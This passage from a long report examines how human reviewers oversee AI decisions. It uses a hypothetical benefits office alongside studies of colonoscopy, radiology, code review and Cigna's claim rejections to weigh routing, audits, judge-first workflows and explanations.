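The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI while they had it. Most of their apparent improvement afterwards disappears after adjusting for which doctors performed the examinations, since some did very few in the last phase (one did only 14). With this adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 1.03 times their odds before getting it (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the intervals overlap and a modest loss would be compatible with both studies.

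Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss that fades once people stop using AI would look less like a permanent decline in skill and more like a habit of searching less. Reviewers are in the Polish doctors' position because they keep working with AI.

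If the habit does fade, regular periods of unaided work might stop it from forming. Caseworkers could decide some claims each week from the file alone, working out normal income from the payslips as they did before they had the system. The Norwegian results support this idea only indirectly, because the researchers did not compare doctors who regularly worked unaided with doctors who did not.

More direct evidence supports practice on failures, though it comes from the laboratory. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays of twelve letters for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback on whether the students had missed a T. With this practice, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the practice came in a block halfway through or was scattered among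 the other displays. They took about 3.0 seconds to decide that a display held no T, compared with 2.8 seconds without the practice, and false alarms stayed rare.

The practice helped only with targets like the ones practised. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the practice displays. Practice at spotting missing documents would therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a misread income. An office would have to build its exercises from the mistakes its own system makes, and those exercises would not cover errors nobody has found yet.

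The evidence is also more mixed than this experiment suggests. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to a screening task did no better than having two people screen. Still, practice has a better record than several measures an office might try first. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not eliminate the effect. Making them wait before answering didn't either, so disabling the "approve" button for thirty seconds may not work.

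### How many files reviewers can read

Suppose the office has three reviewers who each have six hours a day for review, or 1,080 minutes in total. With practice, they can review a file properly in eight minutes instead of ten, so they can review 135 files a day. Reviewing all 1,000 properly would still take more than 22 people. If the three reviewers look at every file anyway, they have about 65 seconds for each.

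The office can spread its reviewers' time over all the files or concentrate it on some of them. Choosing which files get a proper review is called routing. Suppose that reviewers catch 20% of errors when they skim and 80% when they review properly, and that the system again makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions.

| How reviewers spend the day | Files read | Errors in those files | Catch rate | Errors caught |
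|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every file | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Review files likely to be wrong | 135 | 35 | 80% | 28 |
| Review files chosen at random | 135 | about 7 | 80% | about 5 |

The table assumes a fairly good way of choosing files, since the routed files hold 70% of the errors. Routing would still catch as many errors as skimming if the routed files held only 25% of them, because reviewers would catch 80% of that 25%, which equals the 20% caught by skimming. In general, routing catches more errors than skimming when the routed files' share of the errors is greater than the catch rate when skimming divided by the catch rate when reviewing properly. If skimming caught 40% of errors, the routed files would need to hold more than half of them. If it caught only 10%, they would need to hold more than 12.5%, and even 135 files chosen at random (13.5% of the total) would beat skimming.

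The catch rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own. Some evidence from patent offices supports the assumption that haste lowers them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Skimming also exposes 950 correct decisions to a hurried reviewer, a risk the table leaves out. If reviewers wrongly overrode 1% of them, they would create nine or ten new errors and cancel almost everything they had gained. Reviewers of the routed files see only 100 correct decisions, so the same false override rate would produce one new error. Routing should also weaken the prevalence effect, because 26% of the routed files are wrong, compared with 5% of all files, and a reviewer who finds an error in about every fourth file has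 a reason to keep looking.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but perhaps not for long if the number of files keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if the workload grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, doubling a fixed staff of reviewers delays the point at which the workload exceeds their capacity by ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. The argument concerns places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices and courts. It applies less to a benefits office, since AI may help people write longer claims but doesn't increase the number of tenants.

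### Choosing the files

An office can choose which files to review by how much harm a wrong decision would do, how hard the harm would be to undo and how likely the decision is to be wrong. These criteria often rank files differently. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of being wrong about a one-off payment of €40 and a 5% chance of being wrong about €3,000 in housing support. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the small payment first. But the expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the amount, is €12 for the small payment and €150 for the housing support, so the housing claim should come first.

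The ranking changes again if the office considers which harms it can undo. If it wrongly refuses the €40, it can pay the claimant next month, but a woman who loses her flat because her housing support stopped doesn't get the flat back when the office pays the arrears. An office could therefore count only the harm that would remain after a later correction, and give priority to decisions that lead quickly to eviction or debt. Reviewers should also see these files before the letters go out. A check afterwards may be enough for harm that the office can fully repair.

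When an office routes files by harm, the right test is how much harm review prevents, not how many errors it catches. Under the assumed catch rates, skimming every file prevents 20% of the total harm, so routing is better when the selected files account for more than a quarter of the harm, even if they contain fewer than a quarter of the errors.

Offices often use the system's own uncertainty to estimate the chance of an error. Many systems give each claim a score between 0 and 1 and decide it by whether the score is above or below a cut-off. A small change in the evidence would have reversed the decision on claims close to the cut-off, so they are natural candidates for review. The score is a useful guide if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

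But a system can give a wrong answer with high confidence. It uses an inflated income for the woman, and on that figure she clearly doesn't qualify, so her claim gets a score far from the cut-off. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a medical example from W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. An algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays performed well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment instead of the patients' symptoms. When a system relies on the wrong features, its confidence won't necessarily fall in the cases where those features lead to a wrong answer.

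Routing by uncertainty will therefore keep missing confident errors, and nobody will find out because nobody reads those files. Reading a random sample of the files that routing leaves out would reveal some of them. In the example, 865 files go unread each day and hold 15 errors, fewer than 2 in 100. If reviewers spent 160 minutes a day reading 20 of these files, drawn at random, they would come across an error about once every three days.

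That is a poor yield, and it takes time from 20 routed files, which at the average rate would have led to about four corrections. The real loss would be smaller, since the office would drop the routed files least likely to be wrong. In return, after twenty working days the reviewers would have read 400 files and found about seven errors that routing had missed, if they recognised every one. From those seven, the office could estimate an error rate of between about 0.7% and 3.6%, which is rough, but without the sample it would have no estimate. If three of the seven involved irregular earnings, the office could start routing every such claim and ask the developers to fix the fault. Reviewers could also decide the sampled claims without seeing the system's answer, which would give them the unaided practice they need anyway.

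### Two organisations with more output than reviewers could read

A review can take very little time, as it did at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for a given illness, and flags those that don't match. PxDx is much simpler than today's AI models, but it leaves the reviewer in the same position. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

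According to company documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At eight minutes a claim, it would have been 40,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 of the claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. The company declined to answer further questions and did not respond to detailed ones about the numbers.

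The doctors reviewed claims this quickly because of what Cigna wanted the system to do, not simply because they had fallen behind with their work. Rejecting a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay cheap claims. Once a signature took a second, rejecting them became cheaper than paying them. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that built the system, told reporters that manual review of every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Asking individual doctors to be more careful would therefore not have changed the speed of review.

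The reported speed is not a measure of how many rejections were wrong, but at least one was. An outside doctor decided that a patient's $350 blood test had been medically necessary, seven months after the test and after Cigna had upheld its rejection once. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx rejection. An organisation that relies on complaints to find its errors will miss most of them, especially when the sums are small. Checking a random sample of decisions can also find errors that nobody complains about.

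Software companies have the same problem when AI writes code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before the changes take effect. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

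The company's total output grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per human reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

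The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People thus seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading, and the additional work went into silent approvals. Because total output tripled, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew by a factor of about nine. (A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, so comments are only a rough measure.)

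The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that faults went unnoticed, since someone has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

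He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. Late in the study period, the company they studied began to approve some changes automatically. Choosing such changes deliberately is a form of routing. When a company doesn't choose, its reviewers still skip files, depending on how tired they are or how long the queue is. An AI reviewer can extend the choice to more files, though *Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone must then check the AI reviewer too. Reviewers face the same pressure when AI agents ask for permission before each action.

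### Replacing individual review with audits

If reviewers can't read everything and miss many of the errors in what they do read, an organisation might do better to stop reviewing individual cases. Price makes this argument for medical AI. He contends that most clinicians lack both the time and the expertise to judge an AI system's recommendations, and research shows that they often fail to spot flawed or biased models even with tools designed to expose the flaws. For now, he would give clinicians clear and limited roles in oversight, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test medical AI on the assumption that clinicians will add little, and to approve systems that are safe on their own. Experts would then spot-check those systems or audit random samples of their output.

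The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization nevertheless all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). Toro-Tobon shares Price's doubts and argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

Price's case gets stronger as systems improve. In the benefits office, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they create. Suppose they catch 80% of errors. With 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, they correct 40, so review does more harm than good if they override more than about 4% of the 950 correct decisions. With 10 errors, they correct 8, and the limit falls to 0.8% of the 990 correct decisions. The physicians in the intensive-care simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. The alternative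 dose may have been just as good there, but benefits reviewers who overrode 29% of correct decisions would create far more errors than they corrected.

Audits have their own drawback, since they do not protect people whose cases are decided before anyone finds the fault. If the office audited 135 random decisions a day instead of reviewing files in advance, it would find about 5 errors a day after the letters had gone out, while routing in the example corrects 28 beforehand. The audit does better only if its findings lead to lasting repairs. Suppose that one fault causes 10 of the 50 daily errors. The audit would find about one of these errors a day, and after a week the pattern might be clear enough for the developers to correct the fault, which would prevent 10 errors every day from then on. The office would need to remove more than half of all errors in this way to match routing.

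Whether it could do so depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Developers can correct a rule that misreads irregular earnings. They can do less about a claimant whose unusual circumstances aren't recorded in any file, and here a person who knows the case has an advantage. Price says that clinicians currently adjust for such situation-specific factors, so a system that works without clinicians would have to perform well without those adjustments. Audits also require staff and expertise. Price observes that many smaller or underfunded hospitals can't test AI systems locally because they lack both, and they might find it equally hard to run audits.

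The case for removing people is weakest when the files they review are well chosen. The 135 routed files contain 35 errors and 100 correct decisions. Reviewers who catch 28 of the errors can wrongly override up to 27 of the correct decisions and still reduce the total number of errors. An office could therefore accept Price's argument for the many low-stakes, reversible decisions and keep individual review for a small number of doubtful or dangerous ones. Price would give clinicians a similarly limited role in the short term.

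Before the office lets any group of decisions through unread, it needs evidence that the system is accurate enough without human review. If auditors who miss nothing find no errors in 300 randomly chosen files, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At eight minutes a file, this takes the three reviewers a little over two days. But if only 2% of claimants have irregular earnings, the sample will contain about six of them, far too few to show how the system treats that group. Price raises a similar concern about medical AI. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information about the racial make-up of their data. Before the office could stop reading claims from people with irregular earnings, it would have to draw a separate sample of those claims.

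## Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the AI's answer

Once the office has chosen which files a person should read, it has to decide when that person sees the system's answer. In an AI-first workflow, the woman's housing claim opens with the proposed refusal on the screen. The reviewer reads as much of the file as seems necessary, then accepts or overrides the refusal. In a judge-first workflow, the reviewer reads the payslips, works out the woman's normal income and records a decision to grant or refuse before seeing the system's answer. The screen then shows the proposed refusal, and the reviewer keeps or changes the decision.

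Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. Hospitals used it to prevent diagnostic errors before AI, for example through checklists, compulsory pauses and asking doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer should help for two reasons. The reviewer has no recommendation to anchor on while reading the file, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible. For example, a reviewer who has recorded a decision to grant a claim, and then sees that the AI recommends refusing it, has to choose between the two. If the reviewer had seen the AI's recommendation first, they might never have realized that they would have granted the claim on their own.

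To correct an error when judging first, a reviewer must get the claim right alone and then keep that answer after seeing the AI's. If reviewers are right alone on 90% of the claims the AI gets wrong, and keep 60% of those right answers, they catch 54% of the errors. Judging first should raise the 90%, but it doesn't help reviewers keep their right answers. Reviewers who always keep their first answers also keep the wrong ones, which adds false overrides.

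Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer has to decide each claim from scratch. Nobody can do that while skimming every file, so the method suits only files that the office has selected for a proper review. Reviewers may resent having to reopen a decision they thought they had finished. And a hurried reviewer can defeat the method by entering a guess just to see the system's answer.

### The experiment behind the recommendation

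Much of the case for cognitive forcing in AI review rests on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

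Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them ask for the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Another condition had no AI.

| Choice of the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
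| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse than people who had no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-percentage-point gain on those meals should have raised overall performance by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. People must therefore have done roughly 5 points worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think in general but provides little evidence about judging first in particular.

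Buçinca and colleagues reported that people performed best when the AI was wrong with the designs they trusted and liked least. This is a correlation across designs and participants, and the average dislike was mild. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, which is not a significant difference, though they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. An office that chose a screen by asking its reviewers which they preferred could still end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

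The benefit also depended on the user. The researchers split participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people high in the trait became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. That group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

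The best support for judging first comes from a later experiment that tested the order of judgement directly. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's advice first or work without AI. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading advice was that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement and that the teacher should call on students at random.

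When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first chose the right plan and reason in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. Both groups could revise their answers, so a second look alone doesn't explain the gap. When the advice was sound, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss in accuracy from judging first.

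Half of the advice was misleading, far more than in most real systems, and trainee teachers may have weaker views of their own than experienced staff. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and an expert panel decided which answers counted as right. Even so, the result matches the theory's prediction. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as trainees without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

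### Physicians who gave up correct answers

In a German experiment, judging first did not protect participants from the AI's errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision and 11 were more experienced. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened first and recorded an answer and their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and revise their own.

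The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but chose its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy, averaged over both groups, fell from 81.5% on the first ten recordings to 58.3% on the last ten.

In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, the judge-first group was right 52.1% of the time and the AI-first group 64.6%. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the share of wrong AI answers each group rejected. The researchers had expected judging first to help, but it apparently hurt.

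The gap is uncertain, however. It is only slightly more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The researchers found a significant difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the blocks, but none between the groups over the whole experiment. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

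In the judge-first group, participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so they could still tell normal from abnormal heart sounds. Yet from the second block onwards, their final answers were worse than their first ones. Judging first had produced independent judgements, as intended, but many participants then abandoned them. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

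Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the first answer had fallen significantly by the third block, even though those answers were as good as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have read each disagreement as their own mistake. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and the changes behind it were small. By the last block, trust in the AI and confidence in the final answers had each dropped by only about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

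Deferring to the system can also seem reasonable, as it can for a benefits reviewer who reads quickly. A physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the system's advertised accuracy of 96% would expect to disagree with it on about 22% of recordings, and to be wrong in most of those cases. Each disagreement therefore looks like the physician's mistake, and the physician can recognize that the system has failed only from how often they disagree. With a system that is always wrong, they would disagree on about eight recordings in ten. If the system worked as advertised, the chance of eight or more disagreements in ten would be well below one in a thousand.

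Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned after the experiment that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5% said that its reliability had declined (33.3% of the judge-first group and 41.7% of the AI-first group).

Participants saw a visual display of the heart sound alongside each recording. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They therefore can't separate the effect of the AI's wrong answers from that of the mismatch, which the judge-first group met at both stages of every trial in this block. All participants also went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. Real systems rarely fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a physician with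 a patient in the room would have more information than one sound. However, the final answers had already dropped below the unaided ones in the second and third blocks, where sound and display matched.

### Radiologists who kept almost every answer

Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those scoring at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

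The red triangle influenced the AI-first readers. They reported 20% of findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's evidence for the two sets was almost the same. Judge-first readers reported 25% and 40%. Across all marked findings, AI-first readers agreed with the AI on 71% and judge-first readers on 65%. For findings that needed immediate care, the gap nearly disappeared (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those regardless of what the AI showed.

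After seeing the AI's results, the judge-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Many of the disputed answers they kept were probably wrong. The AI matched the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists on 94% of findings, and the judge-first readers matched it on 90%. Since the readers' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, these figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The AI-first readers scored only slightly higher, at 91%, because they followed bad advice as well as good.

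Judge-first readers also wanted a colleague's opinion less often. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not marked, they wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for AI-first readers. These percentages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But if an office lets reviewers decide when to consult someone, judging first may make them consult less.

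Judging first did not noticeably slow the work, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the judge-first group felt more slowed down by the AI than the AI-first group did, and called it useful for fewer images (17% compared with 36%). With so few radiologists, the difference in usefulness could be due to chance.

A larger trial with a language model found no strong resistance to the AI and little difference between the two orders. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Once both physician and model had assessed a case, the model could compare their views and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82%. The physicians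 who judged first had scored 75% using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, before they consulted the model.

The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for a patient, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). But the model alone scored 87% on these cases in the main analysis, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so following it early was usually wise. Because the trial tested how well physicians use mostly good advice, it provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice.

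Physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer took 688 seconds a case, and those who saw the AI's answer first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When six participants in the judge-first group who had not followed the instructions were excluded, the gap grew to 92 seconds, about 15%, and became statistically significant. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, though physicians who volunteer for a trial of AI probably like AI more than most physicians do.

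The trial also exposed a fault specific to language models. Judge-first physicians pasted their own answers into the system with the case. The researchers had told the model to assess the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. In the AI-first group, where the model answered before it received the physician's answers, this happened in 3% of cases. Some physicians in either group may have changed their lists to match the model's, but the comparison suggests that the model was anchoring on the physician's answers. Agreement that arises this way does not provide a second check. An office can avoid the problem by generating and storing the model's answer before the model receives the reviewer's.

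### What to do when the reviewer and the AI disagree

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a quicker version of judging first. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In this version, people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right 93.2% of the time overall, which was not significantly different from about 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

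When people were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so no alert appeared. Under the definitions used for the benefits office, the catch rate was about 62% with this design, compared with 72% when people saw the AI's answer at once. This design also lowered the false override rate from about 6% to 4%, which is why overall accuracy did not fall. In an earlier experiment, the researchers let people request the AI's answer whenever they wanted. They did so on about a quarter of the pairs, and overall accuracy did not improve.

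The table compares how often people gave the right final answer in four studies. These are the studies that report results separately for right and wrong AI answers and test judging first on its own. The tasks differ too much to compare rows with each other. For the radiologists, the table includes only findings on which experts usually agree.

| Study | AI wrong, judge-first | AI wrong, AI-first | AI right, judge-first | AI right, AI-first |
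|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 54% | 37% | 65% | 66% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 66% | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 62% | 72% | 96% | 94% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 52% | 65% | – | – |

An office can't count on raising its catch rate just by having reviewers judge first. The intensive-care physicians who stopped most of the unsafe doses had also judged first, but that study had no AI-first group for comparison. After disagreeing with the AI, the German physicians gave up many correct answers, while the radiologists kept nearly all their initial answers, right or wrong. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the German physicians' behaviour, because Schlicker and colleagues got the same results after allowing for experience.

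In both cases, the person who had just made a judgement also had to decide whether to abandon it. An office could give that decision to someone else. Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring a second radiologist's opinion when a reader disagrees with the AI on a critical finding, and they point to a similar rule at a child welfare hotline, where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with a high risk score. They also suggest asking readers to write down their reasons for disagreeing, but this makes overriding the AI more work than accepting its answer.

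In the benefits office, the three reviewers read 135 selected files a day, 35 of which the system has decided wrongly. Suppose any reviewer would decide 90% of these claims correctly from the file alone, and reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the system's. The reviewer and the system would then disagree on about 42 files a day. The table shows daily averages for three ways of settling those disagreements.

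| Who settles a disagreement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer, who always keeps their own answer | 31.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| The first reviewer, who gives way half the time | 15.8 | 5 | 24.2 |
| A second reviewer, who decides from the file alone | 28.4 | 1 | 7.6 |

Adding the second reviewer loses a few corrections but prevents nearly all the false overrides. At eight minutes a file, the extra readings take about five and a half hours a day, almost a fourth person's full review time. The benefit would shrink if both reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, for example because a payslip was missing from the file. It would shrink further if the second reviewer could see the earlier answers, since pairs who monitored the aid together in Skitka's simulation did no better than individuals. The second reviewer should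 therefore receive the claim without either answer. The file should also go to the second reviewer automatically, because judge-first readers seldom ask for help. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so an office would have to try it on a small scale first.

Judging first would be more practical if the office used it only for some claims. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation. For the benefits office, these might be claims where a mistaken refusal could lead to eviction. A few randomly chosen claims would be worth adding, because the AI can be confident and wrong.

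With even a small number of judge-first files, the office could also count disagreements, which the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no easy way to do. If reviewers normally disagree with the system on 14% of randomly chosen claims and the figure rises to 30%, either the system or the reviewers have changed. A supervisor who sees the total can investigate before each reviewer privately concludes that their own judgment is getting worse.

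## What the reviewer is shown

The rest of the screen affects how well the reviewer can check the system's answer, whether they read that answer or the file first. The office could show an explanation of the refusal, the system's confidence in it, the payslips it was based on or a second AI system's answer. Any of these might help the reviewer tell a wrong refusal from a right one, or might only make every refusal more convincing.

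To find out whether a display helps reviewers, the office has to test it on right and wrong decisions separately. Suppose reviewers read 135 selected files, and the system decided 100 of them correctly and 35 incorrectly. Reviewers accept 90% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones, so they create 10 errors and let 14 through. The office then adds an explanation to each decision, and reviewers accept 95% of the right decisions and 60% of the wrong ones. They now create 5 errors and let 21 through, so the total rises from 24 wrong decisions to 26. A study that used only right decisions would have reported that the explanation raised accuracy from 90% to 95%.

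Some favourable studies of explanations leave unclear whether they help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, found that explanations written by a language model made three doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were given. They also reported potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs, so more agreement was not necessarily an improvement.

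### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check. If the explanation is that the woman's monthly income of €1,640 is above the limit of €900, the reviewer can compare the first figure with her payslips. But a reviewer may also trust an answer just because it comes with reasons, and a language model can write a plausible justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

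In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty model. They asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

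Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant, so explanations had no clear effect on how much the biased model reduced accuracy.

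An explanation can reveal a model's mistake without leading the reviewer to override it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a patient without pneumonia whom a biased model had diagnosed with it from signs of age, such as bone density. The explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Highlighting shows where a model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to work out whether that evidence is relevant and discard the prediction if it isn't.

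Other studies of highlighted images had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy significantly. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that highlighting areas of mammograms helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to overdiagnose, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

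*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total, including the mammogram study. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Complex explanations can overload people, while very simple ones can mislead them. In an experiment with 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Showing people several types of explanation didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations either.

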